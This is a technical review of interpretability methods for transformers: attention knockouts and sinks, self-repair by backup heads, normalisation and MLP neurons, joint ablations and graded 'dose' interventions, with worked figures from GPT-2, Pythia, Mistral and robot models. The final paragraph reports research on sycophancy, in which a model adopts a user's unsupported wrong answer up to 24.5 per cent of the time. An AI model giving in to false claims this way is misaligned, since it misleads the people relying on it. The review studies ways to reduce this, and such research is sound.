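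One test for attention sinks used π0.5, the robot model that also features in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Its input starts with a marker for the beginning of the sequence, followed by the image and the instruction. In 12 of the 18 layers of the part that produces actions, this marker got more attention than the image tokens or the instruction tokens. In layer 1 it received 78 per cent of all attention, but its value vector had a length of only 0.73, against medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for language tokens. Masking a token that receives 78 per cent of the attention multiplies the weight on every other token by about 4.5.

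Zheng and colleagues compared masking and value zeroing on this marker, first in the layers and then in the robot's final actions. They computed the change in each layer's attention output with everything else held at its normal value.

| Edit to the starting marker | Mean change in a layer's attention output | Median change in the final actions | Simulated tasks completed, of 250 (107 unaltered) |
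|---|---|---|---|
| masking | 5.67 | 0.036 | 116 |
| value zeroing | 2.96 | 0.238 | 140 |

Masking disturbed the layers about twice as much as value zeroing, as the sink example would lead one to expect. Yet it moved the final actions far less, and did so from all 15 starting states they tried. (For scale, two unaltered runs with different random noise differ by about 0.33.)

These results don't contradict each other. The first column measures the length of the change but not its direction, and later layers respond much more to some directions than others. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, a change of (3, 0) affects it, while a longer change of (0, 5) does not. Each layer was also measured separately in an otherwise normal run, whereas the final actions reflect edits in all 18 layers over ten rounds of refinement, in which changes can cancel or build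 up. The layer averages also exclude cases where the marker held nearly all the attention, about half of the data at layer 1.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the marker's value with its value from a different scene, the actions barely changed (the median change was 0.003). The marker thus supplies nearly the same vector every time, which suggests that value zeroing removes a constant the rest of the network is adjusted to. Masking removes the constant too, but replaces it with more of the content that the head was already reading. It is unclear why masking disturbs the actions less, since the layer measurements show that this extra content doesn't come close to recreating what was lost.

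Zeroing the marker's value also raised the number of completed tasks, from 107 to 140 in one run and from 114 to 129 in another. Masking gave a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Zheng and colleagues have no explanation for the improvement, but it shows that a token can have the high attention and small value of a sink and still affect behaviour.

Earlier work had also called the first and last of the model's 50 action tokens sinks, because they attract extra attention. The excess was slight and came from their position in the sequence. Together they received 5.4 per cent of the attention among action tokens, compared with 4 per cent under an even split. Their values were of ordinary size. Masking or zeroing both tokens changed the success rate by about 3 points, which was within the noise. Replacing their values with those from another scene lowered it by 3 to 7 points, while the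 same replacement on two tokens near the start of the sequence lowered it by 28.4 points.

This last comparison is hard to interpret because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it executes both comparison tokens but never the last action token. Zheng and colleagues also didn't mask or zero the comparison tokens. A wrong value can mislead the model where a missing one would do no harm, so their results don't show whether a knockout would have identified the tokens that mattered.

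In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) give a stronger demonstration that attention mass and importance can differ. They searched for a single input vector that would make a frozen language model reproduce a long text word for word. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold over 1,400 tokens on average. But placing such a vector in front of the original text made the model worse at using that text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

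The vector also became a sink, drawing 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some layers. Tarasov and colleagues used knockouts to test whether it did its damage by taking attention that the text needed. Blocking the vector in any one of the late layers, where it drew the most attention, changed almost nothing. When they extended the block upwards from the first layer, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal once the block covered the first several layers. When they extended it downwards from the last layer, accuracy did not recover until the block reached those same early layers.

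The upward sweep is the decisive evidence, because the model recovered even though the late layers were free to attend to the vector. The downward sweep alone would be weaker evidence, since other tokens might already have relayed the vector's influence. The result also held in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. In terms of the formula, a large $m$ in the late layers did little harm, either because $u - v$ was small there or because it pointed in a direction that didn't affect the answer.

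### Controls matched for attention mass

The change from masking equals $m(u - v)$, so two cuts that remove different amounts of attention can have different effects even if the tokens involved are equally informative. A common control blocks the same number of randomly chosen tokens, but this is a poor match if the tokens of interest receive more attention, or take part in more edges, than random ones.

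The choice of control changes the conclusion in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026). Xiang trained small eight-layer models whose position codes include a paragraph number. In these models, a token attends less to tokens in other paragraphs than to equally distant tokens in its own. Xiang measured this reduction on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no reduction, then tested whether a few heavily used tokens caused it. The candidates were the 5 per cent of tokens that contributed most to the reduction, mainly common words such as "the" and "and" in prose, and spaces and punctuation in computer code.

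| Attention blocked across paragraphs | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.481 | −0.305 | −0.772 |
| to the top 5% of tokens | −0.001 | +0.079 | −0.106 |
| to the same number of random tokens | −0.468 | −0.296 | −0.762 |
| to random tokens, with the same number of pairs removed | −0.090 | +0.034 | −0.219 |

In the first three rows, blocking the heavily used tokens nearly abolishes the reduction, while blocking as many random tokens hardly changes it. This difference comes mostly from the number of pairs of positions removed, since heavily used tokens take part in far more pairs. When Xiang matched the number of pairs removed, random tokens accounted for 81 per cent of the original reduction in WikiText-2, 72 per cent in the code and 111 per cent in OpenWebText, where the sign reversed. The identity of the tokens added only 14 to 18 percentage points.

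Xiang attributes most of the effect to the amount of attention removed. The control doesn't quite test this, because it matches the number of pairs but not the attention weight on them. If common words draw more attention per pair than random ones, even the remaining 14 to 18 points could come from the amount of attention removed.

The outcome here is also attention, rather than the model's answers, so renormalisation affects it directly. If the removed pairs held 30 per cent of a token's attention, each of its surviving weights would rise by a factor of 1.43, or 0.36 on the logarithmic scale, which is more than the reduction in OpenWebText. The comparison with pairs inside a paragraph cancels some of this rise, but not for tokens with no earlier paragraph. This could have made a reduction look like an increase. Xiang presents the analysis as exploratory.

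Ordinary knockouts allow a closer match because the experimenter can read the attention weights from the intact run. For each head and reading position, the experimenter would add up the attention on the tokens of interest, then block other tokens that together hold about the same amount. The control set has to exclude the sink, which would otherwise supply most of that amount by itself. When the tokens of interest hold more than half of the attention, no match exists, and the best alternative is to report how much they hold alongside the effect.

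Even a null comparison is hard to interpret unless the two sets of hidden tokens receive similar amounts of attention. In Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' medical model, hiding all the image tokens changed about as many answers as hiding an equal number of random tokens. If the random tokens received more attention than the image tokens, hiding them blocked more attention, and the image may have mattered more than the comparison suggests.

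## Does the rest of the network compensate for a cut?

Suppose an attention head adds 2 logits to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. An experimenter removes the head, and the lead shrinks by only 0.5. The head's direct effect, which goes straight from its output to the logits, was still 2. Later components must have offset the other 1.5, by adding more to the right answer than they normally do or by taking less away from it. This is self-repair, and it separates the direct effect from the total effect, which is all that an ablation measures:

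$$\underbrace{-0.5}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{-2}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{self-repair}}$$

A cut can also have little effect because of redundancy, where the same information reaches the answer by another route in the intact model. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits that run in parallel and feed an OR. Either circuit is enough, so cutting one changes nothing after the OR. A repaired cut can leave the output looking the same, but at least one later component then adds something different to the residual stream.

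If the route was redundant, the intact model didn't need the edge. But if later components repaired the cut, the head contributed 2 logits in the intact model, and the measured effect of 0.5 understates its role.

The answer can also survive a cut because its lead over the alternatives was large. If two heads each add 2 logits to a large lead, removing one lowers the lead by the full 2 but doesn't change the answer. Measuring logit difference instead of accuracy reveals the drop. Self-repair is harder to deal with because it changes the logits themselves.

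### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the second clause. Their circuit for the task includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

At the second "John", the circuit's first heads detect that the name has appeared before and write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream. Four heads at the final position then read this information and change the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John". Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit. Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the names but lower their logits.

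Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, even though these heads raise the right answer more than any others do. When Wang and colleagues looked again for heads with a direct effect on the answer, they found new ones and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

Of these eight, four already looked much like name movers in the intact model, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". Some were probably doing a little of the same work before the cut, so even here redundancy and repair can't be sharply separated.

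Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way should learn not to rely too much on any one part.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout can't be the general explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

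"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each prompt, it replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the final position with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention sublayer in layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other attention sublayers hardly changed. The paper names this compensation after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

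Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits, so a direct effect of 2 would appear as a drop of about 0.6. Part of the response came from attention, as in layer 20, and part from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer but lowered it less after the cut. The MLPs' share grew with depth. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the size of the response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs, so very little of the compensation there came from other attention heads taking over.

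The ability to compensate for a deleted attention layer looks wasteful, since no user ever deletes one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training produces it because components sometimes break during training, and networks that tolerate this do better. They have not tested this explanation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing whole layers on factual prompts is a special case, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of its training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect.

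Many late heads showed self-repair, in several model families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit a little. It also varied greatly from token to token. Later components could offset most of the effect of removing a head on one token and hardly any on the next, and sometimes they offset more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved. For one head in Pythia-410M with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not clearly predict how much the logit dropped when the head was removed. An experimenter therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

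Some repair even appeared for heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can respond. The cause is the final normalisation. Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the vector by a scale $S$ proportional to the vector's length. A head that supports the leading answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The scale falls to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If the removed head fed only into this last step, the change in the logit is

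$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The same formula holds for a logit difference. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 logits, the head supplied 1 of them, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 1.02, so the lead falls by 0.82 instead of 1, although no component has changed its output.

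Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30 per cent, but they describe this in some places as a share of the head's direct effect and in others as a share of the repair. If the direct effect were 2 logits and the repair 1.5, 30 per cent would be 0.6 logits under the first definition and 0.45 under the second. They also looked only at the 2 per cent of tokens where each head mattered most, and capped each token's share between 0 and 100 per cent so that extreme values would not dominate the average. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than a precise measurement. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied a different task, true-or-false judgements. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to normalisation and explain the rest as a counterweight already present in the intact model.

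Rescaling multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it hardly ever changes which token has the highest logit. This kind of repair therefore has almost no effect on knockout results scored by accuracy, but it can change results scored by probability or logit difference.

The second mechanism is in the MLPs, where some neurons subtract from what an earlier component has written. If a head adds 2 logits and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 70 per cent of that, the pair contributes 0.6. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the total drop is 0.6 logits instead of 2. The apparent repair of 1.4 logits is the subtraction that no longer happens, and no other component has taken over the head's role.

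A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so it would be hard to prevent this compensation by disabling a fixed list of them. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

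### Copy suppression and backup reading

Attention heads can subtract in the same way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a second "love", since the word is already in the context. The head's query reads this prediction from the residual stream and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. It then lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's output.

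Copy suppression acts on a token that the model already predicts. In the sentence about the store, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the final position, and the suppressing heads attend to "Mary" and reduce that prediction. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and reduce the prediction by less. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how each later head's contribution changed. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total change. This figure is for one task in one small model, and it covers only repair by attention heads.

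Unlike the suppressing heads, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it and more when they haven't, and they raise the logit of what they attend to. It is less clear which part of the name movers' output they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly encodes the prediction "Mary", most backup heads behaved much as before, so something else in the output must be reducing their attention to the name.

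Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream carries a signal that a name is needed, which the name movers act on and then cancel. If the name movers are missing, the signal would remain until a later head with the same ability reads it. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. This is suggestive, but the experiment has the same effect as deleting every layer in between, which could have caused the copying for other reasons.

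Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what came after the current token last time, are also a problem for their idea. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that later components do not repair the loss of these heads. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads did not eliminate the ability in any model tested, and removed only 3.6 per cent of the gain from it in GPT-2 large. Later components may have repaired the loss, or other heads may have been doing the same job all along, and the percentage alone can't distinguish these explanations.

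### How much each mechanism repairs

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the task with two names and split the repair into parts. They removed the heads that fetch the right name and measured

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct effect removed and $H$ is the drop in the logit difference. $R$ is the suppression that lifts, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Lifted suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

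They then removed similar direct effects from six Pythia models and repeated the experiment while holding chosen heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Values in the table are in logits, rounded to two decimal places. A negative drop means the right answer's lead grew.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Drop with all responses allowed | Drop with main backup heads held | Drop with suppressing heads held too |
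|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The rest of the network more than made up for the damage in the three smallest models, but more than half of the damage reached the output in the three largest. This is partly because larger models suppress the right name less before the cut. Suppression took away about 1.1 logits at 410M and 0.2 at 12B, so the largest model could recover little by reducing it.

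In the 1B model, one form of compensation could replace another. Nearly all of the helpful response from attention came from one backup head, yet holding that head fixed changed the result by only 0.1 logits. When Gupta and colleagues also held the suppressing heads fixed, the drop rose to roughly the full direct effect. Presumably, when only the backup head was held fixed, the model predicted the name less strongly, so the suppressing heads suppressed it less.

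In the larger models, the drop with both groups held exceeds the direct effect. The experimenters had chosen backup heads that respond helpfully, and the components they left free include some that respond harmfully. (At 1.4B, holding the heads also reduced the direct effect removed to 0.71.)

The decline in self-repair may not hold for large models generally. Gupta and colleagues found a similar decline in a second model family, OPT, but they used the same templated sentences. On a different task, Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70 per cent of its losses.

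### From removed heads to blocked edges

Nearly all of this evidence comes from removing or altering heads and layers, whereas an attention knockout leaves the head running and changes which positions it can attend to. But later components receive only the residual stream, so their response depends on how that vector changed, not on whether a head or an edge was removed. Repair can also occur without complete removal. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, which left the heads working but reduced their direct effect by 1.70 logits, and the logit difference fell by only 0.54. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also counts resilience to swapped layers as self-repair.

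All the mechanisms could therefore follow a knockout, but not equally. In the name task, an experimenter could block the final position from reading "Mary" in every head of layers 9 to 11, the last three in GPT-2 small. Neither the name movers nor the suppressing heads could then read the name from that position, and the backup heads couldn't replace the name movers because they would be blocked too. If the name movers add 3 logits and the suppressing heads subtract 1, the knockout lowers the lead by 2, which is a fair measure of the connection's net contribution.

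Blocking the edge only in the name movers would leave the backup heads free to read the name. A window of layers is in between, because heads above it can still read the blocked position. Cuts in a few chosen heads and narrow windows are therefore the most exposed to backup reading, and a cut in all layers rules it out for the blocked edge. Normalisation and subtracting MLP neurons can respond to all of these cuts. (The softmax's own redistribution of weight happens inside the head that the experimenter cuts, so it is a separate problem.)

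This complicates a rule that Shi and colleagues use for robot models. If blocking a route in all layers does severe damage but blocking it in any window of three, five or seven layers has only a mild effect, they infer that the route is probably spread over many layers. That inference is reasonable, but backup reading would produce the same pattern. The intact model might read the position at only one depth, with later layers reading it only when the earlier read is blocked.

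Gupta and colleagues also tried a much narrower cut, removing the name-fetching heads' output from the input of selected later heads while every other component still received it. The backup heads then showed almost no response or a slightly negative one, although they had responded clearly when the fetching heads were removed entirely. The suppressing heads still suppressed less. So the backup heads seem to respond to a wider change in the network, while the suppressing heads seem to respond to the missing input itself. This cut was between components, whereas an attention knockout cuts between positions. A knockout also changes the residual stream for everything downstream, so in this respect it is closer to removing the heads.

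The most direct test for attention edges is in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, a strip of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" At the final position, a colon after "Answer", 32 attention heads find the right panel and retrieve its letter. When the researchers blocked those heads from reading the image, the model still gave 88.2 per cent of its answers.

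Gandikota and colleagues found that the tokens between the shape's name and the colon had also received the letter from the image. Blocking both paths left 2.6 per cent of answers. Because those tokens come before the colon, a cut at the colon can't have changed what they hold. The second copy of the letter must therefore have existed in the intact model, which makes it redundancy rather than other heads at the colon taking over.

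The copy existed before the cut, but the colon may have started to rely on it only afterward. That would also be a form of self-repair, because later components would have changed what they do. The same may have happened in Salazar and colleagues' results on naming objects, where the answer did not depend on the question tokens in the intact model but did when the direct route was blocked. An experimenter could settle this by recording what the heads that read the intermediate tokens contribute with and without the cut.

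Some connections in the same model have no such backup. Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 heads that determine which panel the colon attends to. When they blocked those heads from reading the earlier text, only 7.8 per cent of answers survived, compared with 99.8 per cent when they blocked random heads from the same layers.

### Does partial repair hide the main components?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is often less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Researchers who search for a circuit usually want to know which components belong to it, not exactly how much each one contributes, and a few components matter far more than all the others. If one head's direct effect is 4 logits and a typical head's is 0.1, cutting the important head still causes a drop of 1 logit after 75 per cent self-repair, which is ten times the typical head's unrepaired effect.

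They acknowledge that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow tasks, and that components near the borderline can be misclassified if repair differs between them. For example, a 5 per cent drop would make the name movers, the most important heads in the circuit, look minor.

The argument is also weaker for attention knockout than for a search over heads. A typical knockout compares two or three sets of tokens, and blocking each set often has an effect of similar size. For example, the largest drops that Geva and colleagues found from blocking the subject and from blocking the relation were fairly close. If later components compensated for half the effect of one cut and none of the effect of the other, the order could reverse.

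It also doesn't help when a result close to zero is used to claim that the model doesn't use a connection at all. Effect sizes from different models may not be comparable either. Gupta and colleagues removed nearly the same direct effect from Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B, and the right answer's lead rose slightly in one and fell by 0.58 logits in the other.

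## Can joint or graded interventions recover what a single cut misses?

If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, blocking one alone has no effect, and only blocking both reveals the dependence. The name task in GPT-2 small comes close to this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and the eight backup name movers, and measured how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from its normal 2.57 logits.

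| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks minor by itself, but together they account for half of the lead. Random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects.

A joint drop larger than the sum of the individual drops can come from redundancy or self-repair, because in both cases the second route works when the first is cut. A joint drop smaller than the sum suggests that the routes depend on each other. For example, if A feeds B and B feeds the answer, cutting both does no more damage than cutting either one.

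Measuring accuracy can also make additive effects look redundant, because a correct answer with a large lead may survive either cut alone but not both together. Gandikota and colleagues counted the answers that survived when they blocked both routes to a letter in an image, so this effect could explain part of the damage they found.

### Too many combinations

Testing every pair of heads is feasible in both models. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776. At the speeds Gong and colleagues report for 48 prompts on one GPU, testing all the pairs would take under four minutes in GPT-2 small and about a day in Llama.

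But removing pairs isn't enough, because removing one name mover and one backup leaves two name movers and seven backups in place. Testing every set of three heads in Llama would take about a year, and GPT-2 small has around nine quadrillion sets of eleven heads.

Testing pairs of attention edges takes even longer. In a 20-token prompt, each position can attend to itself and every earlier position, which gives 210 pairs of positions and 30,240 edges across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing all of the roughly 457 million pairs of edges would take more than three months of computing, even though GPT-2 small is one of the smallest models researchers study.

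An ordinary knockout groups edges across heads, layers and tokens, which greatly reduces the number of combinations to test. Three candidate routes between an image, a question and the final position give only eight combinations of cuts, so an experimenter can run them all. This works only if the experimenter already has a good idea of what the routes are.

### Searching for the backups of a known set

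Gong and colleagues reduce the search by fixing one side of it. The experimenter supplies a primary set, such as the name movers. The method removes each other head from the intact model, then removes it again from a model that already lacks the primary set, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. With $z_X$ for the logits after removing the set $X$, $S$ for the primary set and $u$ for a candidate head, the score is

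$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore unaffected by a change that shifts all logits equally, and it gives most weight to likely tokens. It can be computed without knowing the right answer. A head that has the same large effect before and after scores zero, and a backup that matters only afterwards scores high.

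For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set. The score captures every interaction between a candidate and the three name movers, including those that involve all three at once. The higher-order interactions add little here, since a version limited to pairs of one candidate and one name mover ranked the backups almost as well.

The top eight heads included four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included six. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The figure was 67 per cent for the best method that estimates a head's importance in the intact model. The other four heads in the top eight aren't necessarily mistakes, since the original list of backups may be incomplete.

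Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model: removing it has no effect, and its gradient is zero. The real backups were easier to spot. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers, with nothing removed, scored 93 per cent. So candidates can sometimes be found without a joint cut, but showing that they matter requires one.

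The method depends on being given the right primary set. When Gong and colleagues supplied other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, worse than guessing. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave 94 per cent, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced the figure to 74 per cent.

The score also detects only one kind of repair. A head that suppresses the answer can help restore it by suppressing it less after the cut, but its effect is then smaller than before, so the head falls to the bottom of the ranking.

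Evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads in each of eight models, then ten more heads chosen by growth. In all eight, the second removal did more extra damage than removing ten random heads. But removing the next-strongest induction heads instead did more damage than the growth-based choice in three models, and one gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better on average. Across four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between growth and independently measured repair averaged only 0.12.

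### Cutting by degrees

An ablation compares a model with and without a component. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed a component's signal in steps and measured how later components responded at each step. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted.

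In every model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Call such a neuron's activation $a$ on the given statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. The experimenters set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's value. At the midpoint, $\lambda$ is 0 and the neuron no longer separates true from false.

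Ordinary ablations also fit on this scale. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation corresponds to a dose of −2, which overshoots the false value. For a pair with activations of 5 and 4, the same ablation is a dose of −9, so zeroing the neuron on both pairs amounts to two very different interventions.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at each dose. They found that the contribution of a component $r$ follows a straight line between doses of 1 and −1:

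$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope, called a counterweight, contributes more to the original verdict as the main neuron's signal is withdrawn. A component with a positive slope passes the signal on, so its contribution also falls, which makes the damage worse.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A reliable slope does not guarantee a good fit, and for two of the 68 the line explains less than a tenth of the variation. Most fit much better, especially when true and false statements each get their own intercept.

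As a stronger test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the average responses at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 per cent of a component's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the old ones, many other smooth curves would also have passed this test. At doses beyond −1, the response usually levels off.

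### Released or recruited?

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral illustrates the claim by Ahmad and colleagues that compensation is already present before the cut. Its fitted contribution to the verdict is $-0.39 - 0.40\lambda$ logits, where $\lambda$ is the dose. The neuron subtracts about 0.79 logits in the normal model ($\lambda = 1$), 0.39 at the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), and about zero at $\lambda = -1$. It only stops subtracting, but an ablation study would record a repair of up to 0.79 logits.

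The same law also describes components that look just like backups. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has the line $0.095 - 0.093\lambda$, so it contributes almost nothing in the normal model ($\lambda = 1$), 0.10 at the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) and 0.19 at $\lambda = -1$. Any backup that responds in proportion to what is missing would also have a constant slope. The law rules out a component that stays off until the damage reaches some threshold, but it doesn't show that every negative slope is an opposition being lifted.

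This matters for GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the name task followed the law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the famous backup is a coupling already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' measurements support the idea of a steady response. They scaled down the output of the name movers in quarters:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Right name's lead | Average drop from also removing one backup |
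|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

The backups' importance rises in nearly equal steps from the first quarter on, with no sign of a switch. As a group, these heads already added 0.57 logits directly in favor of the right name before the cut, and 1.68 once the name movers were gone, so "opposition" is the wrong word for their effect, even if the slope is negative.

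Rushing and Nanda found self-repair noisy and of several kinds, and thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues present their law as that single explanation. Some of the noise may well come from uncontrolled doses, which would have varied with the unrelated text that Rushing and Nanda happened to draw. But the law's successful predictions were for averages over several hundred statement pairs, and an average can be regular even when single prompts are very noisy. The law also doesn't explain how a component comes to have its slope. A head that copies names and a neuron that subtracts from an earlier signal can both have a negative slope, even though their mechanisms differ.

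Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent for normalisation and Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5 per cent conflict less than they seem to, because the lower figure is a maximum for three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive factor, so it can't explain why a component here changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

However, deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its partner's may not. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound doesn't extend to deletions. When Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers but held the normalisation at its intact scale, the backups' effect still grew 81 per cent as much, so normalisation contributed to the growth but wasn't its main cause. An attention mask replaces content as well as removing it, so it could lengthen or shorten the residual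 stream, and the experimenter can measure which it does.

The dose results come almost entirely from one true-or-false task, measured at a single position. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", so the ratio of counterweights to other components they found, 52 to 16, may not hold for components in general.

### Grading an attention edge

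An attention edge can be weakened by degrees too. Instead of minus infinity, the experimenter adds $\log \eta$ to the attention score, with $\eta$ between 1 (no change) and 0 (a full knockout). If the blocked positions held an attention mass $m$, they now hold

$$m' = \frac{\eta m}{1 - (1-\eta)m}$$

This is a poor scale for a dose, because softmax bends it:

| $\eta$ | Mass left, from 0.1 | Mass left, from 0.5 | Mass left, from 0.9 |
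|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.333 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the blocked positions, halving $\eta$ has little effect. The output would change little until late in the sweep, and an experimenter could mistake this pattern for a backup that compensates at first and then fails.

It is better to choose the remaining mass and solve for $\eta$ separately in each head:

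$$\eta = \frac{m'(1-m)}{m(1-m')}$$

The head's output then changes linearly with $m'$, so any nonlinearity in the final result must come from the rest of the network.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas, but its aim is to make models less likely to give in to a user's unsupported claims. The method weakens attention to the words that express the claim, and uses a target mass only to strengthen attention to relevant evidence. Without modification, Qwen3.5-9B adopted the user's wrong answer 24.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 14.6 per cent at an $\eta$ of 0.5, 6.0 at 0.3 and 1.9 with a full mask. When the user's claim was correct, the full mask lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 92.9 per cent, while the two weaker settings did not reduce it.

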